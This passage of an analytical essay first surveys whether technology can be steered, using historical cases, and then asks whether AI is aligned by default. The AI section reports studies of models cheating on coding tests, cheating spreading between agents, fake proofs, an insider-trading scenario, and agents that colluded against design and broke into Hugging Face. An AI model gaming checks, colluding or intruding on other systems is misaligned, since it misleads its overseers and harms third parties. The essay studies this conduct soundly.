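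Racing between developers weakens the case for speed, because that case relies partly on good policy. A society may be rich enough to want a great deal of safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and still not get it if each developer fears that a rival will go ahead without safety measures. Bostrom's short pause would come just when the system is ready and the reward for launching first is greatest. He expects company leaders or policymakers to have more choice then than they have now, but in a close race they may have less.

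## What the history of technology shows

These models all assume that somebody can choose how fast technology advances, or at least how carefully to build it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize think people have much less choice, and their evidence is mostly historical.

### Whether inventions arrive on schedule

*The future of AI is already written* claims that people discover, rather than design, a "tech tree" in which each technology makes others possible. Its main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray, and their legal fight went on until 1879, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium.

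The essay also compares civilisations that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, a nobility, tax officials and professional soldiers. GPT-4 is a recent example of a technology built soon after it became feasible. OpenAI trained the language model in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available.

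Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* mentions a 1922 list of 150 such examples and a 1961 list of 261. But Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show only that multiple invention can happen, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. Potter reports Clancy's tentative estimates that around 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within the next decade. If that chance stayed at 8% per decade and the original inventors had never lived, about half of all inventions would still be missing 80 years later.

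The true wait is probably shorter, because once somebody publishes an invention, other people have little reason to invent it again. Secret inventions don't have this effect. By 1973 mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. They didn't publish it, and American academics had reinvented it by 1977. So when many capable people want something and have the means to make it, losing one inventor may delay it by only a few years.

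Even a convinced determinist can accept that the details of a technology are not inevitable. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly thinks that somebody was bound to invent the electric light bulb, but that it did not have to have a filament of carbonised bamboo. This matters a great deal for safety, because safeguards are usually details of this kind.

Drago replies to the Aztec example with the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts, and the Maya had no wheeled vehicles even though they had paved causeways, one over sixty miles long. The Incas had llamas that could have pulled carts, but used them as pack animals instead. In the second century BC, the Greeks built a geared machine for predicting the movements of the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex for well over a thousand years. In *No True Scotland*, AI governance researcher Matthijs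 Maas argues from a collection of similar cases that more paths are workable than people assume, though he takes seriously the objection that premodern societies may be a poor guide to modern ones.

Barnett and his colleagues could answer that all these societies would eventually have acquired the technology. Drago objects that nothing could ever refute this, and he is right if the claim has no date. For AI, the next few decades are what matter, and a better theory would explain why some technologies have arrived almost on schedule while others were delayed for centuries.

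### When competition leaves no choice

Allan Dafoe, who now directs work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed one in 2015, when he was an academic. He began from a puzzle in his field. Historians who study one invention closely see people arguing, following fashions and running into dead ends, so they conclude that people shape technology, whereas those who study many centuries see steady trends that nobody seems to control.

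Dafoe thinks both groups are right about what they observe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared them to scientists studying water. One has shown that wind makes waves and another that stones do, and both scoff at a colleague who has noticed that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead but can't explain why.

His own explanation for the long trends is military and economic competition. Any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a rival adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the group must follow or risk losing its resources to the rival. People often foresee this and act early, so competition can shape a decision even when no war or bankruptcy is imminent.

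His clearest case is Japan. Its rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for over two centuries, until Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Dafoe overstates the loss when he says Japan lost the technology of firearms, since the historian David Howell has shown that many villagers kept guns to drive animals off their crops. But Japan had certainly fallen far behind, and it could do so safely only because it was an island that was hard to invade. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly calls such retreats exceedingly rare.

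This theory is more useful than a general claim that the future is fixed, because it predicts where people have a choice. It predicts that people will have more choice where a technology gives its users little advantage, where rivals are far away, or where rivals can agree not to compete. Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined in modern times, though fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

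In his reply to Mechanize, Kulveit says he thinks its essay overlooks the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together and could then choose its path. Another participant answered that such a change would take one to five centuries, while the problem with AI will arrive in 10 to 50 years. That answer seems too pessimistic, because people don't need a new kind of civilisation to agree on one technology, and governments have sometimes done so within a few years.

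Dafoe's account doesn't imply that the technologies that prevail are good for people. He mentions farming, which probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years but spread anyway. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of determinism and argues that this is a reason to fear AI. If technology largely determines how societies treat their members, a technology that makes most people's work unnecessary is alarming.

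### Technologies that people held back

In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being. Karpf's *The Myth of Technological Inevitability* quotes him as saying at the time, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Scottish researchers had cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and President Clinton had responded with a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly. Yet almost thirty years after Seed's announcement, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

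Mechanize's founders reply that one generation is a short time, and that cloning brings no quick and overwhelming advantage. A critic of their essay thought a country could gain enormously from millions of copies of great scientists such as John von Neumann. But the country would have to wait about 25 years to find out whether the copies were good at science, so the founders are probably right that cloning is an easy case for restraint. It still shows that laws and widespread disgust can hold back a technology whose benefits come slowly.

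Biological weapons are a harder case, since several great powers had developed them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning the weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Anthrax that leaked from one of its sites in 1979 killed at least 66. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that no country openly has such a programme today, though some may exist in secret. But no army now relies on these weapons, which few people in 1960 would have predicted. The United States found them easier to give up because it had nuclear weapons, which fits Mechanize's claim that people can forgo a technology when they have a substitute.

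Nuclear weapons are the essay's best example because they have no substitute. The first attempt to bring them under international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes the test bans and non-proliferation system that followed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Governments started or considered 31 to 38 national programmes, most of which ended without a bomb, and no explosion has been larger than a Soviet test in 1961. Determinism therefore correctly predicted that someone would build the bomb, but it overestimated how many countries would.

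Maas collected many more examples in a 2022 essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. Some of these projects were expensive or useless, and Maas admits that it is hard to work out why people dropped them. But in a few cases, he finds that treaties, public opinion or worries about risk made a real difference.

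None of this refutes the narrow claim that people can't forgo a technology offering a fast, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage. But hardly any technologies fit that description, and nuclear weapons may be the only one everyone agrees on, so there is very little evidence for the claim. As Drago complains, one can also dismiss any counterexample by deciding afterwards that whatever people gave up must not have been decisive.

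If AI does fit the description, the record of restraint is not very encouraging. Maas himself thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier with other technologies. Many abandoned projects needed years of spending before they could produce anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. There are many AI companies, and they can sell each improvement as they go. He concludes only that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint than they usually are.

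### When, by whom and with what safeguards

Much depends on when people build a technology, even if the determinists are right that every sufficiently useful one will eventually be built. China kept the secret of silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although anyone who stole it could have made a fortune. People can also bring a technology forward. Drago argues that AI arrived early because of unusual choices, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind modern language models and the donations that started OpenAI as a non-profit. Mechanize's founders accept part of this, since they say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it. If they can hasten it, other people can presumably slow it down.

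It also matters who develops a technology first. The world after 1945 would have been very different if Germany had built the first atomic bomb, even though the physics was the same everywhere. *Water Above the Ocean* makes a similar point about the end of the British Empire. It argues that Britain was bound to lose America, Canada, Australia and India. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

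Dafoe gives the seatbelt as an example of a missing safeguard. Inventing it did not require a car, and no law of physics or economics prevented it from being ready when cars went on sale. But Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T.

Drago's favourite example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar power for decades when it could not compete with coal, and the price of panels then fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Barnett and his colleagues would call this another easy case, because one source of electricity can replace another. Dafoe is also wary of such examples, because he suspects that people often took the path that was cheapest anyway, and that investing earlier in a different one would have changed less than people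 think.

Dafoe also explains why this kind of steering is difficult. Someone has to spot two workable paths before the market does, which is hard because anyone who can do it could make a fortune. They then have to predict where each path leads, including the later technologies that grow out of it. He still considers the effort worthwhile, and counts AI safety research as an example.

### How five harms ended

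Being able to change the course of technology is of little use if that course would have been good anyway. The table compares five well-known cases using the same four questions. People remember these cases for the size of the harm or the recovery, so they are not a random sample.

| Case | Did anyone foresee the harm? | Who corrected it? | How long did it take? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
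| Child deaths in industrial cities | Partly, though most doctors blamed bad air | Engineers, health officials and taxpayers | 35 years from London's first cholera epidemic (1831–32) to its last (1866), and longer for other diseases | The conditions, but not the deaths |
| Stagnant wages in industrial Britain | Some workers and economists did | Mostly investors and employers, with help from unions and Parliament | About 60 years (1780–1840) | Not for those who lived through it |
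| Leaded petrol | Yes, by 1925 | Scientists and regulators | 98 years (1923–2021) | The exposure, but not the damage to children's brains |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Not for the first four decades | Scientists, governments and manufacturers | 13 years from warning to treaty, and about 80 more for full repair | Mostly |
| Accidental nuclear war | Yes, from early on | Officers on duty, weapons engineers and diplomats | Still unfinished | Near-accidents needed no repair, but nobody could undo a war |

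The fall in child mortality is the best evidence for optimism. Around 1800, roughly 43% of the world's children died before the age of five, and in 2022 fewer than 4% did. But industry at first made cities deadly. William Farr, a government statistician, calculated that a baby born in Liverpool around 1841 could expect to live 26 years, compared with 45 in the county of Surrey. London built its great sewers only after the stench of the Thames became unbearable in Parliament in the summer of 1858. The sewers worked, even though most of the people responsible wrongly thought that the smell spread disease.

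Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from public works. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water accounted for about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later studied data from 25 cities and found that neither water treatment nor the other measures they examined had contributed much. The physician Thomas McKeown attributed most of Britain's improvement to better food, which people could buy as they grew richer. If he was right, much of the improvement came from ordinary economic growth.

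The evidence for vaccination is stronger. In a 2024 study in *The Lancet*, Andrew Shattock and colleagues attributed 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccines. Vaccines are themselves a technology, but having one isn't enough to end a disease. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and smallpox was still killing millions of people in the 1960s. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to eradicate it in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. An optimist can fairly call public health ordinary effort, but the results still depend on people making that effort.

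Wages in early industrial Britain are better evidence that things can improve without a plan, though slowly. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Gregory Clark, using different price data, finds that wages began to rise earlier, so the period of slow wage growth may have been shorter. Parliament limited child labour in textile mills from 1833, but Allen thinks wage growth sped up mainly because factory owners had reinvested their profits for long enough to give most workers better equipment.

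That is a success for markets, but a person who started work at ten in 1780 would have been 70 when it came. Some groups never recovered. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and fewer than 50,000 in 1850. Weavers had seen the danger, and so had the economist David Ricardo, who in 1821 added a chapter to his main book admitting that machinery could harm workers.

Leaded petrol is strong evidence against the view that people correct harms once they know about them. General Motors' engineers found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. At a government conference in 1925, doctors including Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public. Officials found no sufficient reason to ban leaded petrol, and for the next four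 decades the industry paid for most of the research on whether the fumes were harmful.

Fuel makers could have used alcohol instead of lead in petrol, and the engineers who chose lead knew this. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or nearly three each.

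Thomas Midgley, who found the lead additive, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that made refrigerators much safer because they don't burn or poison people. Hardly anyone suspected that CFCs were harmful until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that they would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to halve CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later agreed to phase it out completely. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

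The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting gases, is the closest thing we have to a model of successfully steering technology. It was easier than usual because a few large companies made most of the gases and could profit from selling substitutes, and because rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Compliance still needed monitoring. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

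Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, but there have been alarming incidents. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later judged that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet officer named Vasili Arkhipov reportedly refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine under attack. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, and nobody knows how close any of these events came to war.

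Governments did learn from some of these scares. They added coded locks to weapons and, in 1963, set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. In the worst moments, though, the outcome depended on the good judgement of someone on duty rather than on any policy, and such judgement is too unreliable to count on for ever.

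### Early ignorance and late dependence

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why corrections tend to come late. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, much else depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Dafoe gives the example of American cities, which spread out to suit cars and are now hard to rebuild for pedestrians.

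Whether to change technologies early or wait for harm to appear depends partly on how fast the cost of changing them grows. Suppose, for illustration, that changing a technology costs $1 billion at the start, that this cost doubles every year, and that any harm becomes clear after ten years. Fixing a harmful technology then costs about $1,000 billion. If one new technology in 50 proves harmful and nobody can tell in advance which, changing all 50 at the start would cost only $50 billion, so acting early is much cheaper. But if the cost doubles every two years, the late repair costs $32 billion and waiting is cheaper. This calculation leaves out the harm people suffer during those ten years, which is a reason to act early. It also assumes that people would know what to change before seeing the harm. If they would not, the case for waiting is stronger.

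Leaded petrol doesn't fit the dilemma well. Doctors correctly warned of its dangers in 1925, when few cars depended on the additive and a change would have been cheap. But they lacked proof, and the authorities expected critics to prove harm before they would require the industry to prove safety. CFCs don't fit either, because the world managed to replace them even though the warning came after more than forty years of use. Whether a harm is corrected depends on who bears the burden of proof and whether a substitute exists, as well as on how early the harm is known.

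Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still change after they discover a mistake. Changing a technology is harder when it spreads quickly. If most of the economy relies on a technology within five years, but its harm takes twenty years to detect, people will spend fifteen years becoming more dependent on it before they discover the harm. *Water Above the Ocean* similarly objects that Mechanize's plan to speed up automation would leave society less time to prepare.

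### What the record leaves out

The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 is evidence against a very high annual risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is negligible or high enough to make a war likely within a century. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, there would still be a 46% chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. At 3% a year, the chance would be about 10%. History can't include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because only survivors write it. If a nuclear war would have left no survivors, the record may therefore be even less reassuring than these figures suggest.

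Luck is also hard to see afterwards. Manufacturers chose chlorine for their refrigerants for reasons unrelated to ozone. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that they might have used bromine instead, which destroys ozone far more effectively. He thought there would then have been an ozone hole over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before scientists understood the cause.

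A different selection effect makes technology look harder to control than it is. Maas observes that everyone remembers the weapons arms control failed to stop, while abandoned projects appear only in footnotes. Historians who find one may assume it would never have worked. So the record probably makes technology seem safer and more inevitable than it has been.

The victims of too much caution are also hard to identify. AI Impacts notes that regulators have made human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, extremely rare. Nobody can name the people who would have lived if a vaccine had come sooner. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If that is roughly right, people died from air pollution because their countries rejected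 nuclear power out of fear.

Successes that came purely by default are also hard to find. In four of the five cases in the table, somebody had to notice a harm and work against it, often for decades and against people who profited from it. The possible exception is British wages, which may have recovered mainly through ordinary investment. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs and found that two thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065. No such simulation is possible for most technologies, so people have to guess how things would have gone without the corrections.

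Finally, none of these technologies could act on its own or resist being withdrawn. People decided to sell leaded petrol, and when they decided to stop, they had to overcome opposition from the companies that made it.

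## Whether AI systems behave well without special effort

Unlike leaded petrol, an AI agent can take steps that nobody chose. Whether AI turns out well by default therefore depends partly on how AI systems behave when nobody checks each step. Some researchers think ordinary training already makes these systems well-meaning, a view known as alignment by default. Judging this view requires knowing what ordinary training involves.

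### How a language model gets its behaviour

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, such as a sermon or a ransom note, but it isn't yet an assistant. Developers then train it on example conversations, and on pairs of better and worse answers, until it usually responds as a helpful assistant would. Many companies add reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a computer often scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Researchers call it reward hacking, or cheating, when a model scores well without really doing the task.

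In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built small models using all of these steps except reinforcement learning. They trained the models on about 550 billion pieces of text, then on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. About 7% of the conversations and 10% of the pairs were meant to teach safety. They took these safety examples from a standard published recipe, so even ordinary training includes some deliberate safety work.

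"Aligned by default" means something different at each stage of training. For a base model, it means that learning to predict human text is enough to make the model lean towards decent behaviour. For a chatbot, it means that standard training, including its safety examples, is enough to make the model behave well. For an agent trained with reinforcement learning, it means that rewarding success at tasks doesn't undo the good behaviour learned earlier. Someone could accept the claim about chatbots and reject the one about agents, and much of the recent evidence supports that position.

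### From impossible misalignment to nearly impossible alignment

People also disagree about how much help from outside the training process counts as default. *Senses of Alignment By Default*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, arranges the views on a five-point scale.

| Position | What its holders believe | What they think is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong default | Very intelligent systems will have good aims, and misalignment may be impossible | Almost nothing |
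| Semi-weak default | Companies will avoid selling dangerous systems because it would hurt their business | Light regulation, perhaps only transparency |
| Weak default | Business incentives plus normal concern from staff, the public and governments will be enough | Moderate regulation that builds on existing rules |
| Tractable | These normal pressures will fail, but a feasible extra effort would succeed | Much more safety research and active regulation |
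| Intractable | Catastrophe is likely unless development slows sharply or stops | International limits on AI development |

The strong position is that intelligence and good aims are not independent. *Senses of Alignment By Default* finds little evidence for this position and leans towards the tractable position, with slightly under 50% confidence. It also gives substantial weight to the weak default, especially if progress is slow enough for problems to show up early.

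The weak default and the tractable position differ only slightly. People who hold either view expect work on safety to happen, but they disagree about whether staff and governments will do enough of it without an unusual push. An experiment on a language model can show how much work there is to do and whether low-effort measures succeed, but it can't settle that disagreement.

### The case that ordinary training is enough

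In November 2025, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that AI systems had turned out "really nice and somewhat naive". He observed that models kept getting better at doing what developers intended as companies applied more reinforcement learning, despite the older fear that training a system hard on an imperfect measure of success would give it aims that people don't share. He was not fully convinced of his thesis and invited criticism.

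Much of Garriga-Alonso's case reinterprets experiments that others had taken as bad news. In one, the evaluation group Apollo Research had a chatbot play a stock trader. The chatbot bought shares after colleagues gave it an illegal tip and told it that everyone was counting on it. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had correctly guessed what its managers wanted. When the instructions clearly discouraged such trades, misbehaviour fell almost to zero. In another experiment, training against a lie detector reduced lying from 25% of cases to 5%. He adds that models cheat less than he would have expected, that they admit it when asked, and that nobody has seen one plotting to take over the world, even though researchers can read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He concludes that today's tools would probably be enough, with each model helping to align the next.

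Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* suggests why this might be so. Human writing is full of judgements about what people owe one another, such as that they should keep their promises and answer accusations. A model can't predict such text well without learning these patterns, so pretraining should leave it with a rough sense of how people are supposed to behave. Later training then selects from what the model has already learned, instead of having to instil values from scratch. The essay claims only partial alignment, because models learn human vices from the same text. It interprets the misbehaviour that Anthropic reported in its Mythos model, which included attacking a program that graded its work, as the kind of thing overworked, poorly supervised employees do.

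The essay raises the best objection to its own view, that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not necessarily a saint. It answers that a model with a detailed concept of goodness is easier to train towards goodness. That is plausible, but it supports only the claim that alignment is easier than people feared, not that it needs no work.

Readers of Garriga-Alonso's essay had simpler objections. One described asking a chatbot for quotations from a scanned document and receiving invented ones that looked exactly like what he had hoped to find. Another pointed to Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even though the instructions asked it to say if a task was infeasible. Some people replied that the invented quotations were honest errors, but that defence is harder to make for the coding tasks.

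Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He worries about future systems that are smarter than the people supervising them, because those people can't easily tell whether good behaviour reflects good aims or hides bad ones.

### What models say about themselves

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* tried to test the dispute directly, on the premise that if AI systems naturally end up with good values, they should want to have them. The test covered 22 models from five companies and 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "obedient". For each trait, a model rated on a five-point scale how much it would want developers to give it more of the trait, and how much it would want less. The paper also scored each trait for how well it fitted alignment, then calculated the correlation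 between these scores and each model's wishes, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking, but otherwise they differed. Anthropic's models had correlations between about 0.62 and 0.73, while xAI's Grok 4.1 had 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The author had been undecided and became more pessimistic, because if one company can produce a model with no such preference, good values must depend on developers aiming for them.

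A commenter drew the opposite lesson from Grok. Musk had complained publicly that it was surprisingly hard to train Grok away from opinions he disliked, which suggests that the model was being pulled towards the usual friendly character and that xAI pulled it back. The author replied that escaping a moon's gravity is different from escaping a black hole. Both could be right, since a real default can still be weak enough for a determined company to override. The test provides little evidence about whether ordinary training produces good behaviour, because four of the five companies got models with the preferences the author was looking for.

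A bigger problem is that the evidence consists of models' statements. GPT-4o's answers strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although users had widely criticised it for flattery and emotional manipulation. Some of the results also come from the models' tendency to favour pleasant words. After the author adjusted for how positive each word sounds, the correlations for models other than Grok fell by 31% to 77%, and Grok's became negative. The author also counted a wish for autonomy as misaligned, which not everyone would.

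*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) suggests that the problem is general. Contreras wrote a questionnaire for language models and gave it to 25 of them, 30 times each. The answers were highly consistent, but there was still a gap between what the models reported and what they did. Self-reports can still be informative. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 to behave badly and then to behave well again, and the models' descriptions of themselves changed accordingly. So a questionnaire may detect a large change within one model but still be a poor way to compare models from different companies, because the companies have trained them to talk about themselves differently.

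### What models read about AI

Tice and colleagues avoided that difficulty by training their own models. They pretrained four versions of the same small model and changed only what the text said about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's. They then gave each base model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, where the harmful action would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals.

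| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, on scenarios like those in the added documents | Harmful choices, on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the documents had not covered. The effect also lasted through later training. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so the method needs little extra computation. Scores on standard tests of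 ability fell by at most four percentage points.

The bad examples had a much smaller effect. They raised harmful choices by six points on one set of scenarios and not at all on the other, and after the later training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that gloomy writing about AI makes AI dangerous. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the ordinary model's rate of 45% may mean that it had weak leanings rather than bad ones. These were also small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a large model acting as an agent could behave differently.

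This is nevertheless the most informative experiment of its kind for the dispute about defaults. It supports Cosmos Institute's claim that pretraining shapes behaviour, but not the assumption that ordinary text shapes it well, since removing what people had written about AI improved the result. The default behaviour from pretraining depends on what happens to be on the internet, and developers can make it much better with a little effort.

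Associations from pretraining may also explain why cheating can spread to other behaviour. Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat during reinforcement learning became misaligned in other ways too. In passages quoted in the commentary *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the researchers suggest that the model has learned from human text that cheating goes together with bad character. When they added a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, the wider misalignment largely disappeared. Garriga-Alonso takes this as support for his view, because it implies that models can tell right from wrong. The commentary argues that a line of instructions is not a fix at all. I think the remedy is easy to apply, but someone had to discover the problem first.

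### Cheating that spreads between agents

Garriga-Alonso interpreted the stock-trading experiment as showing that models behave once they know what they are not supposed to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents that did know. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to give up and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. In the team experiments, agents could also see their teammates' submissions. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the table shows its results.

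| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

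In the third row, a single sentence about how the system accepted code was enough to make many lone agents cheat, so the 94% in the fourth row reflects both the example and the sentence. An agent might reasonably have wondered which of the two messages its developers meant. But cheating also spread where the system accepted nothing. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and left all submissions unmarked. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

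Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% still cheated despite a warning.

It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not, but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

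Google DeepMind researchers saw something similar with 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, fake proofs spread through the agents' shared library. tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the fakes, warned others and filed complaints, but this did not protect the result because the researchers had given them no power to stop the cheating.

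### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents were told to solve each task in one particular way, but this was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to fool the scoring system. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

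The report offers optimists some comfort. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to seize power. Greenblatt's (2026) own summary of the investigation adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. The circumstances were also unusual. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

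But the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and they joined anyway, partly to help the others. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only when they are unsure what people want. It also makes Cosmos Institute's comparison with overworked employees less reassuring. The agents may have had a familiar human motive, but few overworked employees have hundreds of colleagues who would join them within hours in breaking into another company.

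It is hard to judge how typical these agents were. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. At least one agent that did find it called the plan malicious and refused. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also had to rely on one of the two models involved to read most of the records.

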